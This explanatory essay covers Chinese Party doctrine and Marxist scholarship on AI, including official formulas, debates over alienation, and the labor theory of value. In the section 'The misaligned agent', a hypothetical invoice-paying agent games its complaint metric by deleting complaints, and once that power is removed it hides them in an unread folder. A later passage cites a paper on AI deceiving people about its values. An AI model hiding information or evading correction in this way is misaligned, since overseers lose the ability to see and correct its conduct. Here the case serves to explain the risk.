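# Marxist and "people-centered" official doctrine on AI in China

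## Who writes China's official doctrine on AI, and what it is compared with

The Chinese Communist Party, which rules China as a one-party state, publicly expresses its official doctrine on artificial intelligence (AI) in a few set phrases: AI must be "people-centered", it must develop "for good", and it must stay "secure and controllable". Scholars in university schools of Marxism supply the underlying theory, which holds that AI is a product of human labor and that its dangers come mainly from the social system that uses it. The same phrases appear in speeches by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and in government plans, regulations and philosophy journals. These texts differ in authority, so a reader who takes them all as "what China thinks" will often misjudge what the government has committed to.

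### How a phrase becomes official

A *tifa*, or official formula, is a fixed wording that the Party leadership has approved and that officials and scholars then repeat. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, describes how leaders and their advisers first argue over policy in *neibu* ("internal") channels, meaning drafts and research reports with restricted circulation. Once they agree, the wording appears in the open press, and lower officials repeat it verbatim to show where they stand.

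The argument can be over a single phrase or word. In 1986 a group planning political reform had already agreed on what it wanted, but still spent two days choosing the phrase to describe it ("building a socialist democracy") in the next Party Congress report. In 2013 the leadership raised the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and Party outlets explained why the new adjective was more accurate. The Party Congress meets every five years, and its political report collects the formulas currently in use. China Media Project's *Watchwords the life of the party* (2012) describes each report as the Party's "general lexicon".

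Nearly all official writing on AI in China draws on the principle of coordinating development and security. In 2002 Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, made development the Party's top priority. From 2014 Xi pressed for security to rank beside it, but few others adopted the various wordings he tried. The 2016 five-year plan still put development first, and only in 2020 did the Party's Central Committee endorse an "integrated approach to development and security". Wang counted 40 references to the phrase in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021. An official who wrote in 2023 that AI needs both development and security was therefore following an established Party line, so the statement alone is weak evidence of a new judgment about AI.

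This way of reading has limits. Wang concedes that an analyst in 2014 could not have told a blocked formula from a slow one, because the silence became meaningful only after the repetition began. Counting words within a single speech is even less reliable, and *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, where the Party trains its officials, published a warning against it in 2012. Who approved a phrase and where it appears in a document matter more. This is relevant to "loss of control" (*shikong*), when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, because Xi has seldom used the phrase in public.

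The Party also has formulas specific to AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi told the Party's top leaders in April 2025 that AI should develop in a healthy and orderly way, in a direction translated as "beneficial, safe and fair". The same three adjectives appeared on the front page of the *People's Daily* on August 17, 2026. China Media Project (2026) interpreted them as a promise to the Chinese public that AI will not endanger people.

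### What each kind of text can commit the state to

High-level decisions rest with the Politburo, the Party's body of about two dozen top leaders, and above all with Xi. Central commissions and the State Council, China's cabinet, mostly carry them out, as Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* explains.

Until 2026, outsiders learned Xi's views on AI chiefly from Politburo study sessions. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes these as two-hour meetings at which an academic expert usually lectures and the general secretary adds remarks. One professor needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes a summary. A session mostly publicizes a view the leader already holds. It does not itself order anything, but ministries may cite it later, as the industry ministry did when its 2021 guidance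 on blockchain cited a 2019 session.

The Party leadership and the State Council give orders through central directives, meaning laws, commands and guidelines. *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, an analysis of nearly 5,000 directives from 1978 to 2017, places them at the top of the hierarchy because each one carries the authority of the whole central leadership. The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan is one of these directives. However, this authority does not guarantee action. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision, but in the spring of 2025 ChinaTalk could identify few results beyond a new safety association.

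Ministries and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, write the detailed rules, which bind companies but rank below laws and State Council regulations. They also publish non-binding proposals, such as the Cyberspace Administration's July 2026 initiative on the global governance of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

The Party press explains policy but does not make it. Wang finds that its articles also differ in authority. Editorials in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, rank highest, followed by "commentator" articles, and both express views that the Central Committee has approved. *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal, likewise publishes essays with institutional backing, under its editorial department's name or a house pseudonym. An article under a person's own name is only "semi-authoritative", however senior the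 person, and presents one view among several that leaders may be weighing.

Readers can easily disagree about how much authority an article carries. *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2026), published on the front page of *Study Times* on May 25, 2026, sets out what AI means for Chinese philosophy and social science. Zhang is the Party secretary of Renmin University in Beijing. Introvigne, a sociologist of religion and a critic of the Party, reads the article as the Party laying down a line for officials, academics and policymakers. By Wang's criteria that reading is too strong, because Zhang signed the article, but the article is still more than a private opinion. In 2019 the same newspaper carried a signed reply by a Central Party School official on the correct way to describe the Party's history, and later research showed that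 the reply reflected a wider shift, which its author attributed to Xi.

The table below lists the main texts and events since 2017. In DigiChina's *Forum*, China analyst Rebecca Arcesati considers the speech in the last row Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

| Date | Text or event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan, with targets to 2030 | State Council plan |
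| October 2018 | First Politburo study session on AI | Leader's remarks, in summary |
| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI take effect | Regulators' rules |
| October 2023 | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative | Diplomatic proposal |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision calls for AI safety supervision | Central Committee decision |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Standards body's guidance |
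| April 2025 | Second Politburo study session on AI; Xi calls the risks "unprecedented" | Leader's remarks, in summary |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions on spreading AI through the economy | State Council opinions |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Standards body's guidance |
| January 2026 | Xi warns of loss of control in a session on future technologies | Leader's remarks, in summary |
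| May 2026 | Zhang's article in *Study Times* | Signed newspaper article |
| July 2026 | *Qiushi* essay on keeping AI under human control | Theory journal essay |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai | Leader's public speech |

### The schools of Marxism and their grants

Most of the theory comes from lower down, in the universities' schools of Marxism. Peking University founded the first in 1992, according to a short history of these schools, *高校马克思主义学院的由来和发展* (Chen, 2017). They do research and run the political courses that Chinese students have to take. By late 2020 more than 100,000 people taught such courses in higher education, nearly 60 percent more than in 2015, according to Chinascope's *Ideological and Politics Teachers at Chinese Universities Jumped 60 Percent*. The schools do not claim to be neutral, and the theorist Xin Xiangyang defends this as a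 strength in *Research on Several Important Issues in the Development of Marxist Theory Disciplines*. Xin writes that the discipline has "both academic and ideological functions" and that its tasks include refuting anti-Marxist currents of thought.

Much of the money comes from the National Social Science Fund. MacroPolo's *More Money for Marxism in China's Social Science Research* (2020) reports that the office running the fund at the time answered to a group under the Party's propaganda chief. The fund's spending on grants had grown from 1.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 2.6 billion in 2019, and Marxism was among the three disciplines whose share had risen most under Xi. About 8 percent of all projects had Xi's name or signature ideology in the title in 2018, falling to 3.2 percent by 2020. For the 2026 round, NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Social Science Grants* (2026) lists 350,000 yuan for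 a key project and 200,000 for an ordinary one. Applicants may propose their own topics, and the sponsor encourages them to consult a list of "key research directions".

The state thus funds the argument without dictating every sentence. A scholar's article is not state policy, because no leader has approved its wording and no official has to carry it out. Scholars with grants from the same fund may well disagree with each other, but anyone who set out to contradict an approved formula would presumably have trouble getting funded or published. The articles are good evidence of what a person can argue within the official line and why its supporters find it persuasive, but weak evidence of what a regulator will do next.

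### Two terms from Marx

The scholars start with two terms, productive forces and relations of production. Productive forces are the means and abilities with which a society produces things. In a food-delivery company, they are the scooters, the phones, the dispatch software and the riders' skill. Relations of production are the ownership and class relations under which people work. In the same company, investors own the software, a rider owns little beyond a scooter, and the company alone sets the fee for each trip. A cooperative of riders could use the same software with different fees and shorter hours. A Marxist asking why riders are exhausted will therefore look first at who owns the platform, and only then at how the code works. Marx also held that the forces tend to outgrow the relations, and that when the relations change, law, politics and ideas (the "superstructure") change with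 them.

Zhang applies this scheme to AI almost step by step. Zhang describes AI as a "qualitative breakthrough in productive forces" and a contemporary form of what Marx called general intellect, society's shared knowledge once it has become a force of production. Zhang argues that AI must also reshape philosophy and the social sciences, from their methods to the way universities judge good work, because they belong to the superstructure. Zhang also wants scholars to use AI to build a Chinese system of knowledge that does not depend on foreign concepts, and says philosophy should in turn lead AI's "healthy development" so that it serves Chinese modernization.

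Zhang, a senior Party official at a university, asks scholars to explain AI as a productive force and to help steer it. Zhang also warns that researchers may rely on algorithms and stop thinking independently, that machine-written text may erode originality, and that well-equipped institutions may pull further ahead of the rest. These dangers all concern how people use AI or how its benefits are distributed, and none involves an AI system that works against its users. The article is about scholarship, so this omission proves little by itself, but texts on broader subjects follow the same pattern.

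### The misaligned agent

Much AI safety research, particularly outside China, is about the risk from misaligned agents, which do not fit this pattern easily. An AI system counts as a misaligned agent if its actions keep tending toward a result its makers and users did not intend, and if it finds another route when people block the first. It need not be conscious or want anything in the way a person does.

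Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers' bills. Things can go wrong in at least four ways.

- Misuse: an employee tells the agent to pay invoices from a firm that does not exist. The agent does as it is told, and the bad purpose is the employee's.
- Accident: the agent misreads a decimal point and pays a supplier ten times over. Nobody aimed at this, and the trouble stops once someone notices and fixes the error.
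- Social harm: the agent pays every bill correctly, the company dismisses its clerks, and the owners keep the savings. The system works exactly as designed.
- Misalignment: the developers trained the agent to keep suppliers' complaints low, and it turns out that deleting complaints lowers the count faster than paying bills does. When an accountant takes away its power to delete, the agent diverts the messages to a folder nobody reads. No one gave it that aim, and correcting it once was not enough.

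The categories overlap in practice. A company under pressure from competitors may release an agent it has barely tested, and a Marxist can fairly say that the pursuit of profit caused the trouble. That may explain why the faulty agent is in use, but it does not tell the accountant how to stop it. New owners alone would not solve the problem either, because if a state enterprise or a riders' cooperative installed the same agent, its complaints would still go to a folder that nobody reads.

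Even if the Chinese doctrine treats the risks of AI as social in origin and open to human control, it may still allow for misaligned agents, because "controllable" can be a description or a requirement. An official who believes that AI is controllable by nature, as a tool is, has little reason to look for systems that resist correction, but one who means that engineers must make AI controllable before releasing it has strong reason to do so.

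## Alienation: whether AI dominates people or confirms their powers

Chinese Marxists who write about the dangers of AI usually begin with alienation (*yihua*), the condition in which what people make confronts and dominates them as a foreign power. The idea goes back to notes that Marx wrote in 1844 and never published. It seems to fit AI well, since many people fear that AI, a human product, will turn on them. The scholars disagree about whether AI is such a power, and most of them avoid the older question of whether a socialist country can have alienation at all, which split the Party in the 1980s.

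### Four forms of alienation at one desk

In *Estranged Labour*, one of his 1844 manuscripts, Marx starts from what he takes to be an ordinary economic fact: the more wealth workers produce, the poorer they become. He then describes four things that such work cuts a person off from. A data annotator, for example, might label pictures for an AI system to learn from, drawing boxes around pedestrians in street photographs for a small contractor who pays her a few cents a picture.

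- The product: her boxes go into a driving system that she does not own and may never ride in. The better she labels, the sooner the company can do without her. The product of her work has become a power over her.
- The activity: software chooses the pictures, counts the seconds and rejects any box that is a few pixels off. She does the work only for the wage, and, like Marx's worker, she feels at home only when she is not working.
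- Her "species-being", Marx's term for what makes people human: animals make what they immediately need, while people can choose what to make and how, even for the sake of beauty. The annotator has this ability too, but she spends her eyesight and judgment on boxes in order to eat.
- Other people: annotators compete for the same batches of pictures, the contractor knows her as an error rate, and the engineers who rely on her boxes do not know her name.

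Marx next asks who owns a product that has this kind of power over its maker. He rules out the gods and nature, and concludes that "only man himself can be this alien power over man". By this reasoning, the alien power behind the driving system is its owner.

The argument assumes that every domination has a beneficiary, because Marx reasons that if the work torments one person, it must give someone else satisfaction. That assumption mattered little in 1844, but an AI agent that hides suppliers' complaints in a folder nobody reads may benefit nobody, including the company that owns it. A writer who simply repeats Marx's sentence today rules out this possibility without examining any AI system.

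### The machine and its capitalist application

Marx calls the embodiment of human abilities in a made thing objectification, and he holds that all labor involves it. A carpenter objectifies skill in a table. Objectification becomes alienation only "under these economic conditions", meaning private property and wage labor. If the annotators owned the driving system together and decided how to use it, it would contain just as much of their labor, but on Marx's account it would no longer be a foreign power. People can therefore agree that AI stores human abilities and still disagree about whether it dominates anyone. Yuan Wei (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, argues that AI is an objectification of human powers and that whether it serves people or endangers them depends on the mode of production.

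Marx made a similar distinction about machines two decades later, in *Machinery and Modern Industry*, a chapter of the first volume of *Capital*. The economist John Stuart Mill had doubted whether mechanical inventions had yet lightened anyone's daily toil. Marx replied that this was never the aim of the "capitalistic application of machinery". A worker might need five hours of a ten-hour day to produce the value of her wages, which leaves the owner five hours of unpaid work. If machinery makes the goods she lives on cheaper, four hours may be enough, and the owner then gets six.

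Much of the Chinese argument rests on a passage in the same chapter. Marx argues there that the machine itself shortens working time, lightens labor and adds to the producers' wealth, but its capitalist application lengthens the working day, makes labor more intense and makes the producers poor. He concludes that the conflict comes from the application, so the workers who smashed machines had to learn to attack the social form in which people used them.

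Xiao Feng's *Implications of Capital's View of Machinery for Understanding AI Applications* (2019) quotes this passage in full and extends it to AI. Xiao, then a professor in the School of Marxism at Jiangxi Normal University, first compares how factory machinery and computers work. An engine provides "artificial bodily power", as a computer provides artificial intelligence. A factory machine breaks a craftsman's complicated movement into simple ones, gives each to a separate tool and combines the results at high speed. A computer does much the same with information, reducing it to operations on zeros and ones. Xiao concludes that AI is a more advanced machine, and that what Marx wrote about the application of machines also holds for AI.

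Xiao answers the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns that AI will create a "useless class". Xiao argues that people without jobs are useless only to an owner who wants surplus value from them. If society as a whole owned the wealth that AI creates, the same people could study, make things and look after their health, and all of this would count as work. Xiao concludes that it is better to criticize capital's motives for developing AI than to ask whether AI might turn against people for technical reasons.

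The point about ownership is strong, and it holds however capable AI becomes. The advice to stop asking the technical question is weaker because it depends on an engineering premise. Xiao reasons that a single AI device does one job, as a loom does, so the fear that AI will surpass people overall has no scientific basis, though Xiao allows that many linked devices might come closer. Most AI products in 2019 did do one job, but general-purpose models now do many. Xiao also remarks that people blame bad management, not the machine, after a serious accident, and asks for safety management that keeps pace with the technology. An engineer could accept that if "management" includes finding out what the machine will do when nobody is watching it.

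Xiao adds more cases in two later articles. *From the Machine Paradox to the Intelligence Paradox* (2021) describes technologies that do the opposite of what they should. AI should lighten work and free workers, but data annotators and content moderators work extremely long hours, and some employers use headbands to monitor attention. A delivery platform measures its riders' speed and sets harder targets when they ride faster. In *The Capitalization of Digital Technology and the New Alienation of Labor* (2022), Xiao sorts such cases into four kinds: selling one's emotions on a platform, pushing oneself to work harder under a digital production system, doing unpaid work that passes for consumption, and working under constant surveillance. In both articles, Xiao traces the problem to the capitalist application of technology and proposes socialist application as the cure. Liu Haijun draws the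 same conclusion from *Capital* and its drafts in *The Civilizing Role of AI and the Paradox of Its Development* (2021).

The 2021 article mentions in a footnote the fear that AI itself might take over. Xiao writes that people want a strong AI because present AI cannot do enough for them, but then worry that a strong AI would rule and enslave them. Xiao gives this as an example of a paradox that the article will not discuss.

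### Sun Weiping: AI as a new alien force

Sun Weiping, a philosopher at Shanghai University, treats AI as a power over people in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (Sun, 2022). The article appeared in the journal *Social Sciences in China* in 2020 and in English two years later.

1. Intelligent technology has become the basic technical support of the whole society.
2. A technology in that position dominates people, openly or covertly, and they become the "vassals" and "slaves" of a fast-moving social system.
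3. Intelligent systems also keep taking over work. The "digital poor" lose the opportunities and the sense of worth that labor gives, the economy shuts them out, and their lives become empty.
4. Robots blur the line between human and machine and call into question people's position as conscious agents.
5. AI, which people made, has therefore become a "new external alien force".

Economists and sociologists can check the claims about dependence and lost work. The step from dependence to domination needs more support. A city depends completely on its electricity supply, but hardly anyone there feels dominated by it. Dominating someone usually means getting one's own way against their will, and in summarizing the argument, Sun does not identify who gets their way or mention capital.

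Sun (2022), in *On the Alienation of Consumption in the Age of Digital Capitalism*, argues that two "logics" now act on consumers. The logic of capital is the drive to expand and make a profit. The logic of technology is the tendency of technical systems to favor efficiency and bypass places and people that are of no use to them. Private ownership joins the two. A shopping app that seems to know what its users want better than they do leads them, in Sun's words, into traps that capital has set. Sun quotes Marx's line that only man can be the alien power over man, and adds that this power is now harder to see. Consumers today feel miserable without a phone, unlike Marx's worker, who was miserable at work.

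Sun writes that private ownership amplifies the autonomy of digital technology. Ownership can only amplify autonomy that already exists, so Sun, unlike Xiao, allows that the technology itself could be dangerous. Sun allows this only to a small extent, though, because Sun's logic of technology is a tendency of whole economies, and the article describes no program that works against its own owner.

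### Wang Shuixing: AI as a new confirmation

A month later, Wang Shuixing (2022), a colleague of Xiao's at Jiangxi Normal University, replied in the same journal, *Studies in Marxism*. *Artificial Intelligence and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence* lists Sun's "new alienation" among several "doomsday" theories, along with mass unemployment, the end of humanity and the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Wang Shuixing thinks that Chinese scholars who blindly follow such Western ideas lack confidence. The National Social Science Fund paid for the projects that produced both Sun's article on consumption and Wang Shuixing's reply.

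The argument has six steps.

1. What makes people human lies in their labor and their social relations, and it changes as these change.
2. AI takes over dull and exhausting work, leaves people the work that needs imagination and feeling, and widens their contacts with others.
3. People made AI, so each advance in AI demonstrates their own creative power.
4. AI therefore enriches human nature and is a "new confirmation" of it.
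5. Where AI does harm workers, the social cause is its capitalist application, and people who can invent a technology can also create institutions to govern it.
6. The singularity and human extinction are therefore "counterfactual" risks. What AI will end is wage labor and the capitalist class that lives off it.

Wang Shuixing is right that a machine that takes over a person's tasks does not thereby replace the person, and that AI is evidence of human ability. But evidence of human ability only establishes objectification. The atomic bomb also confirmed what physicists could do. Marx distinguished objectification from alienation because one product can be both an achievement and a threat, so "AI confirms human powers" and "AI dominates people" can both be true. Wang more or less grants this in the conclusion, which says that AI both alienates and enriches people but on the whole enriches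 them. The dispute is then about the balance between the two, which evidence could settle, but the article offers only examples (smartphones, medicine and unmanned factories) and no measurements.

The thesis is also hard to falsify. Wang Shuixing holds that human nature has no fixed limit and grows with technology, so people with edited genes or implanted chips would still be human, only more capable. By that definition, almost any outcome that people survived would count as confirming human powers.

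The word "counterfactual", for which Wang Shuixing refers to the sociologist Anthony Giddens, doesn't give the argument enough support. AI has never caused human extinction, but the fact that a disaster has never happened is little evidence of how likely it is, since this is true of every disaster before the first time. The argument therefore depends on two other beliefs, that AI can never become a subject and that history on the whole moves forward. The belief about history is a Marxist premise that no fact about AI supports.

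### From inventing AI to governing it

Wang Shuixing presents the step from "people can invent it" to "people can govern it" as the attitude a historical materialist ought to take. The article argues from history that people have always governed technology as they used it, and grew more capable by dealing with its dangers. This is a reasonable generalization about looms and steam engines, but it has at least three problems when applied to AI.

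Inventing and governing take different abilities, and often different people have them. A company can train a new model in months, while governments may need years to agree on a rule and find inspectors who understand it.

The step also conflicts with the rest of the article. Capitalist countries invented much of modern AI, but Wang Shuixing argues at length that capitalism cannot make it serve workers. So at least one kind of society can invent AI without being able to govern it well. At most, it follows that humanity will eventually learn to govern AI.

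"Sooner or later" is enough only if people can correct their mistakes. Parliaments passed factory laws after decades of injuries, and they could always pass better ones later. After a real loss of control over AI, people might not have that chance. Wang Shuixing comes close to this worry near the end of the article, warning that relying too heavily on immature AI could have severe and unforeseeable consequences. A footnote quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who fears that people will give AI systems too much autonomy before they understand how limited and brittle the systems are. These warnings are hard to reconcile with the claim that the gravest risks are merely counterfactual.

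The prediction about wage labor extends Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. Wang Shuixing adds that the "intelligent mill" will give socialism and then communism. On this view, AI concentrates wealth and sharpens the conflict between capital and labor until the system cannot last. *AI Examined through Marx's Labor Theory of Value* (2021) sets out Wang's view that only human labor creates value. Yet the 2022 article concedes that AI will not remove alienation by itself and that people have to change their institutions first. The prediction therefore depends on political action that the article does not describe. Xiao raises the darker possibility that workers replaced by AI lose their standing in society and become easier to disregard. If so, automation may weaken the people who are supposed to end wage labor.

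### New papers on both sides

The disagreement continues, and the writers on Sun's side have become bolder. In 2025 Wu Feiyan and Zheng Yiming wrote in *An Exploration into the Multiple Alienation of Human Beings in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that a self-aware superintelligent AI could deepen human alienation. Both work at a school of Marxism in Beijing, and their article appeared in a journal of the Party school of Guangdong province. In their summary, they blame algorithms and intelligent technology and do not mention capital.

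Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun, of Nanjing University's School of Marxism, write in *The Automation of Social Production and Its Consequences* (2026) that a structure independent of human intervention is about to emerge as AI connects everything to everything else. They consider this a stage in the automation that began with the industrial revolution. Like Xiao, they see continuity between machines and AI, but they draw a much less reassuring conclusion from it.

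Philosophers outside the schools of Marxism go further. In *Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI* (2025), which appeared later in the same journal as Sun's original article, Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University regards superintelligence as a new kind of agent, an "other" that people would have to face, rather than just a better tool. *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, by Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, discusses value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in keeping with human values. They fear that AI could instead come to influence people, in three stages: AI deceives people about its values, people hand over decisions to it, and it finally "colonizes" them. The first stage is close to what safety researchers mean by a misaligned agent. As a remedy, Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue propose a balance between humans and AI as two subjects,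 which Wang Shuixing would have to reject.

On the other side, *Examining and Overcoming* (2026) restates the case that AI confirms people's powers, based on the distinction between alienation and objectification. It argues that what people call AI's intelligence consists of computable properties that people gave to a machine, so critics should drop their "romantic" talk of alienation. Wang Yaqi (2026), in *Building a New Human-Machine Relationship for the Intelligent Age*, takes a middle position, arguing that AI is an artifact and belongs to the system of machines that Marx described, but that its intelligence brings a good deal of uncertainty and risk. This concession is modest, but it weakens Xiao's analogy by treating the intelligence itself as a source of danger.

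Wang Meihua (2026) raises a similar worry in *If AI Thinks in Our Place*, published in the overseas edition of the Party's *People's Daily*. Wang compares thinking to a muscle and fears that students who outsource it to AI will lose the ability to think. This is the dependence Sun describes, put in everyday language. Wang's concern is that people will stop thinking for themselves, rather than that AI will do something to them.

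### The debate of 1983 and 1984

Most of these authors write as if alienation belonged to capitalism by definition. Forty years ago some Chinese Marxists denied this. *The Subjectivity in Dilemma* (Lei 2024), a thesis on Marxist humanism in China, describes how Chinese readers after the Cultural Revolution gained access to works by Polish, Hungarian and Yugoslav dissenters who used Marx's early writings to criticize their own socialist governments. Wang Ruoshui, an editor at the *People's Daily*, did something similar and published "A Defense of Humanism" in 1983.

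By alienation, Marx meant that something people have made comes to rule them. Wang Ruoshui held that this could happen without private capitalists. In his account, the people had made Mao their leader and ended up worshipping him. They had appointed officials as their servants, and some of those officials had become their masters. The planned economy had also produced projects that harmed the people they were supposed to benefit.

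Hu Qiaomu, one of the Party's leading theorists, answered in a January 1984 speech on humanism and alienation. He argued that the mature Marx had used "alienation" to describe the class conflict of capitalism. In his view, socialist China's faults did not come from its system, and calling them alienation treated socialism as if it were capitalism. Lei writes that Hu and another conservative theorist, Deng Liqun, also organized a conference to rebuke Wang Ruoshui and others for "spiritual pollution" and "bourgeois liberalization". The reformist leaders Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang thought the essay suited the reforms. The struggle over Marxist humanism went on for about a decade, and Hu Qiaomu's answer became the orthodox one.

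Recent papers fit that answer. Song Xiangqing and Cheng Siying (2024), in *Research on the Realization Path of People's Better Life*, attribute the alienation caused by AI to its "capitalized application" and propose Chinese modernization, which they call people-centered, as the solution. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025), in *Limits and Validity of Labour Emancipation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, find that AI creates new forms of alienated labor and that open-source communities cannot end capital's control of the technology. They too expect Chinese socialism to solve the problem.

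This alone does not show that the old debate still has an effect. Marx himself blamed private property in 1844, so a scholar who had never heard of Wang Ruoshui could come to blame capital just by reading Marx. Sun's examples of alienation include people at one table who message each other on WeChat and Weibo, both Chinese services, and Xiao's include delivery riders and workers in monitoring headbands. Neither asks whether a system run by officials could do the same to people, although Wang Ruoshui had asked almost exactly that. This omission is better evidence of the debate's effect, because Hu Qiaomu's verdict would explain it and Marx's text does not.

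The link is still an inference. Xiao, Sun and Wang Shuixing do not cite the debate in their main articles, and a scholar may avoid criticizing the state for more immediate reasons, such as wanting a grant. The verdict also did not end the use of the word "alienation", as the article in the Guangdong Party school's journal shows. Wang Shuixing even writes that alienation will persist throughout the transition to communism. The Party places China in an early stage of socialism, so the sentence, read literally, applies to China, though Wang Shuixing does not say so.

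### If the state owned the annotator's company

If the capitalist application of AI causes alienation, then public ownership should remove it, or at least reduce it a good deal. Suppose the city government buys the annotator's company and the driving system. The profits now go into the city budget. The software still counts her seconds, and because the city's plan sets a deadline for the project, the new manager introduces the headbands that Xiao describes.

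The driving system now legally belongs to the whole people, and so in a small way to the worker, but she has no more say over it than before. She does the same work, still only in order to live, and an official instead of an investor now sets her quota. Marx wrote that when workers face their product as a hostile power, someone else must be master of it, and this is still true of her although the master has changed.

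A defender of the thesis could reply that the city's company competes with private ones, so the pressure of capital reaches the annotator through the market. That is plausible, and it would explain the quota. But it also means that public ownership does not solve the problem as long as the market remains, and China has no plans to abolish the market. The defender could add that the profits now pay for hospitals and schools. If they do, this is a real gain, even though the annotator still has to wear the headband, and it answers part of the complaint about exploitation.

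The most promising reply is Xiao's own diagnosis that machines harm workers because one group owns them and another uses them, so the machines are used to meet the owners' needs. By this standard, the city's purchase helps only if the annotators gain some control over the quota, the software and the headbands. Xiao goes no further than "socialist application" and does not explain how the annotators would get that control.

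Sun is more specific and proposes open algorithms, ethical review, penalties for those responsible for harmful systems, a tax on data, and giving consumers a basic share in the capital their data creates. Sun also wants a state-backed central database to protect people's data. These measures are all meant to restrain capitalists and technical elites, and the article does not discuss who would restrain the state that keeps the database. Wang Shuixing sees even less of a problem and counts smart cities and smart governance among the developments that enrich human nature.

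None of the three examines a Chinese state-owned system that its workers resent. The companies they accuse by name are nearly all American, such as Google, Apple and Microsoft. China has thousands of state-owned firms, and a researcher could ask their employees the questions Marx asked about the factory: who decides the pace, who can refuse, and who gets the time the machine saves. If the answers were much the same as in private firms, ownership would explain less of the domination, and control over the system more, than Xiao and Wang Shuixing suppose.

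## Labor and value: what Chinese Marxists say AI does to work

Wang Shuixing's prediction that AI will help end wage labor depends on the labor theory of value, which is central to Marx's economics. According to this theory, only human work creates new economic value, so even an advanced machine creates none. Chinese Marxists use the theory to argue that automation will undermine capitalism, while a socialist country can automate as much as it likes and give people the time saved. Most economists outside the Marxist tradition rejected the theory long before AI existed.

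### How the theory counts value

Marx defines the value of a good as the labor time that society normally needs to make it. For a loaf of bread, this includes the hours that went into the flour and the oven. He calls the loaf's usefulness as food its use value, which is distinct from its value. In the simplest version of the theory, goods sell at about their values.

An owner spends money on two things.

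- Constant capital (*c*) pays for machines, materials and software, which only pass on value they already contain. If an oven took 1,000 hours to build and lasts for 10,000 loaves, each loaf takes over a tenth of an hour from it.
- Variable capital (*v*) pays wages. Workers can produce more value than they cost.

Surplus value (*s*) is the extra value workers produce in the unpaid part of the working day, and Marx traces all profit, interest and rent to it. A product's value is *c* + *v* + *s*, and the rate of profit is *s*/(*c* + *v*). Marx also calls machines and materials dead labor, because they store past work, as opposed to living labor, the work people are doing now.

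Suppose the data annotator's employer buys a model that draws most of the boxes, so a few people only have to check them. The amounts in the table are hours of labor.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant capital (*c*) | 50 | 90 |
| Variable capital (*v*) | 50 | 10 |
| Surplus value (*s*) | 50 | 20 |
| Value of the product | 150 | 120 |
| Living labor (*v* + *s*) | 100 | 30 |
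| Rate of profit | 50% | 20% |

Each hour of work now yields more surplus because the goods that workers live on have become cheaper. But only 30 hours of work remain, so the owner's investment of 100 now brings a profit of 20 instead of 50. Marx thought the rate of profit would tend to fall across the whole economy as owners spent more on machines relative to wages, although he listed several forces that slow the fall, such as longer hours and cheaper machines.

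Firms buy the model because the first buyer makes a higher profit than its rivals. Suppose the old method produces 100 batches of pictures at 1.5 hours of total labor each, and the new one produces 120 at one hour each. While its rivals still use the old method and charge 1.5 per batch, the first firm can charge 1.4, win their customers and take in 168. Wages have not fallen yet, so it pays 15 for its 30 hours of living labor, and its total costs are 105. Its profit is 63, or 60 percent of its costs, while its rivals make 50 percent. Once they copy it, the price drops to one, wages fall, and every firm makes 20 percent.

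*The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives* (Yang Tianyu, 2026) describes the first steps of this sequence for AI, in which every firm has a reason to adopt the technology because it hopes to gain extra surplus value.

### Why Wang Shuixing thinks AI creates no value

Wang Shuixing's 2021 paper begins with a January 2020 ruling by a Shenzhen court that an article generated by a Tencent program was a work under copyright law. Wang considers whether a program that can write an article also creates value as a writer does, and answers that the court only protected the program's owner. Wang argues that engineers gave the program its purpose and the data it works on came from human society, so what people call the program's "labor" is part of a longer process of human labor.

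On this view, a program passes its value on to its products until the firm scraps it. An hour of human work creates the same value with or without AI, and only the quantity of goods changes. Wang Shuixing quotes Marx's point that an early adopter loses its advantage once the machine has spread through the industry, and that surplus value then turns out to come from the workers who use the machine, not from those it replaced.

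The claim that AI creates no value is a sound reading of Marx, but it is also true almost by definition. If "value" means human labor time, no experiment could find an AI system creating any. The best defense of the definition is that value describes a relation between people: how a society divides up its work and who can claim the product. The Chinese economist Te Li takes this view in *From Classic Labor to the Labor of the 'General Intellect'* (2026), an article for the American socialist magazine *Monthly Review*. This view makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes "AI creates no value" a claim about wages and property, which puts no limit on what an AI agent can do, including hiding suppliers' complaints.

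Wang Shuixing has another reason for defending this point. He argues that admitting AI could completely replace human labor would negate the labor theory of value and the foundations of classical Marxism. One stated purpose of the article is to strengthen belief in Marxism, but the damage a conclusion would do to Marxism is not evidence against it. It is also doubtful that complete replacement would negate the theory. If machines did all the work, there would be no labor left for the theory to measure, but that would not make it false. Marx considered this possibility, and so, in part, does Wang Shuixing, who expects that AI may one day do all the work people now do to survive and leave them free for creative activity.

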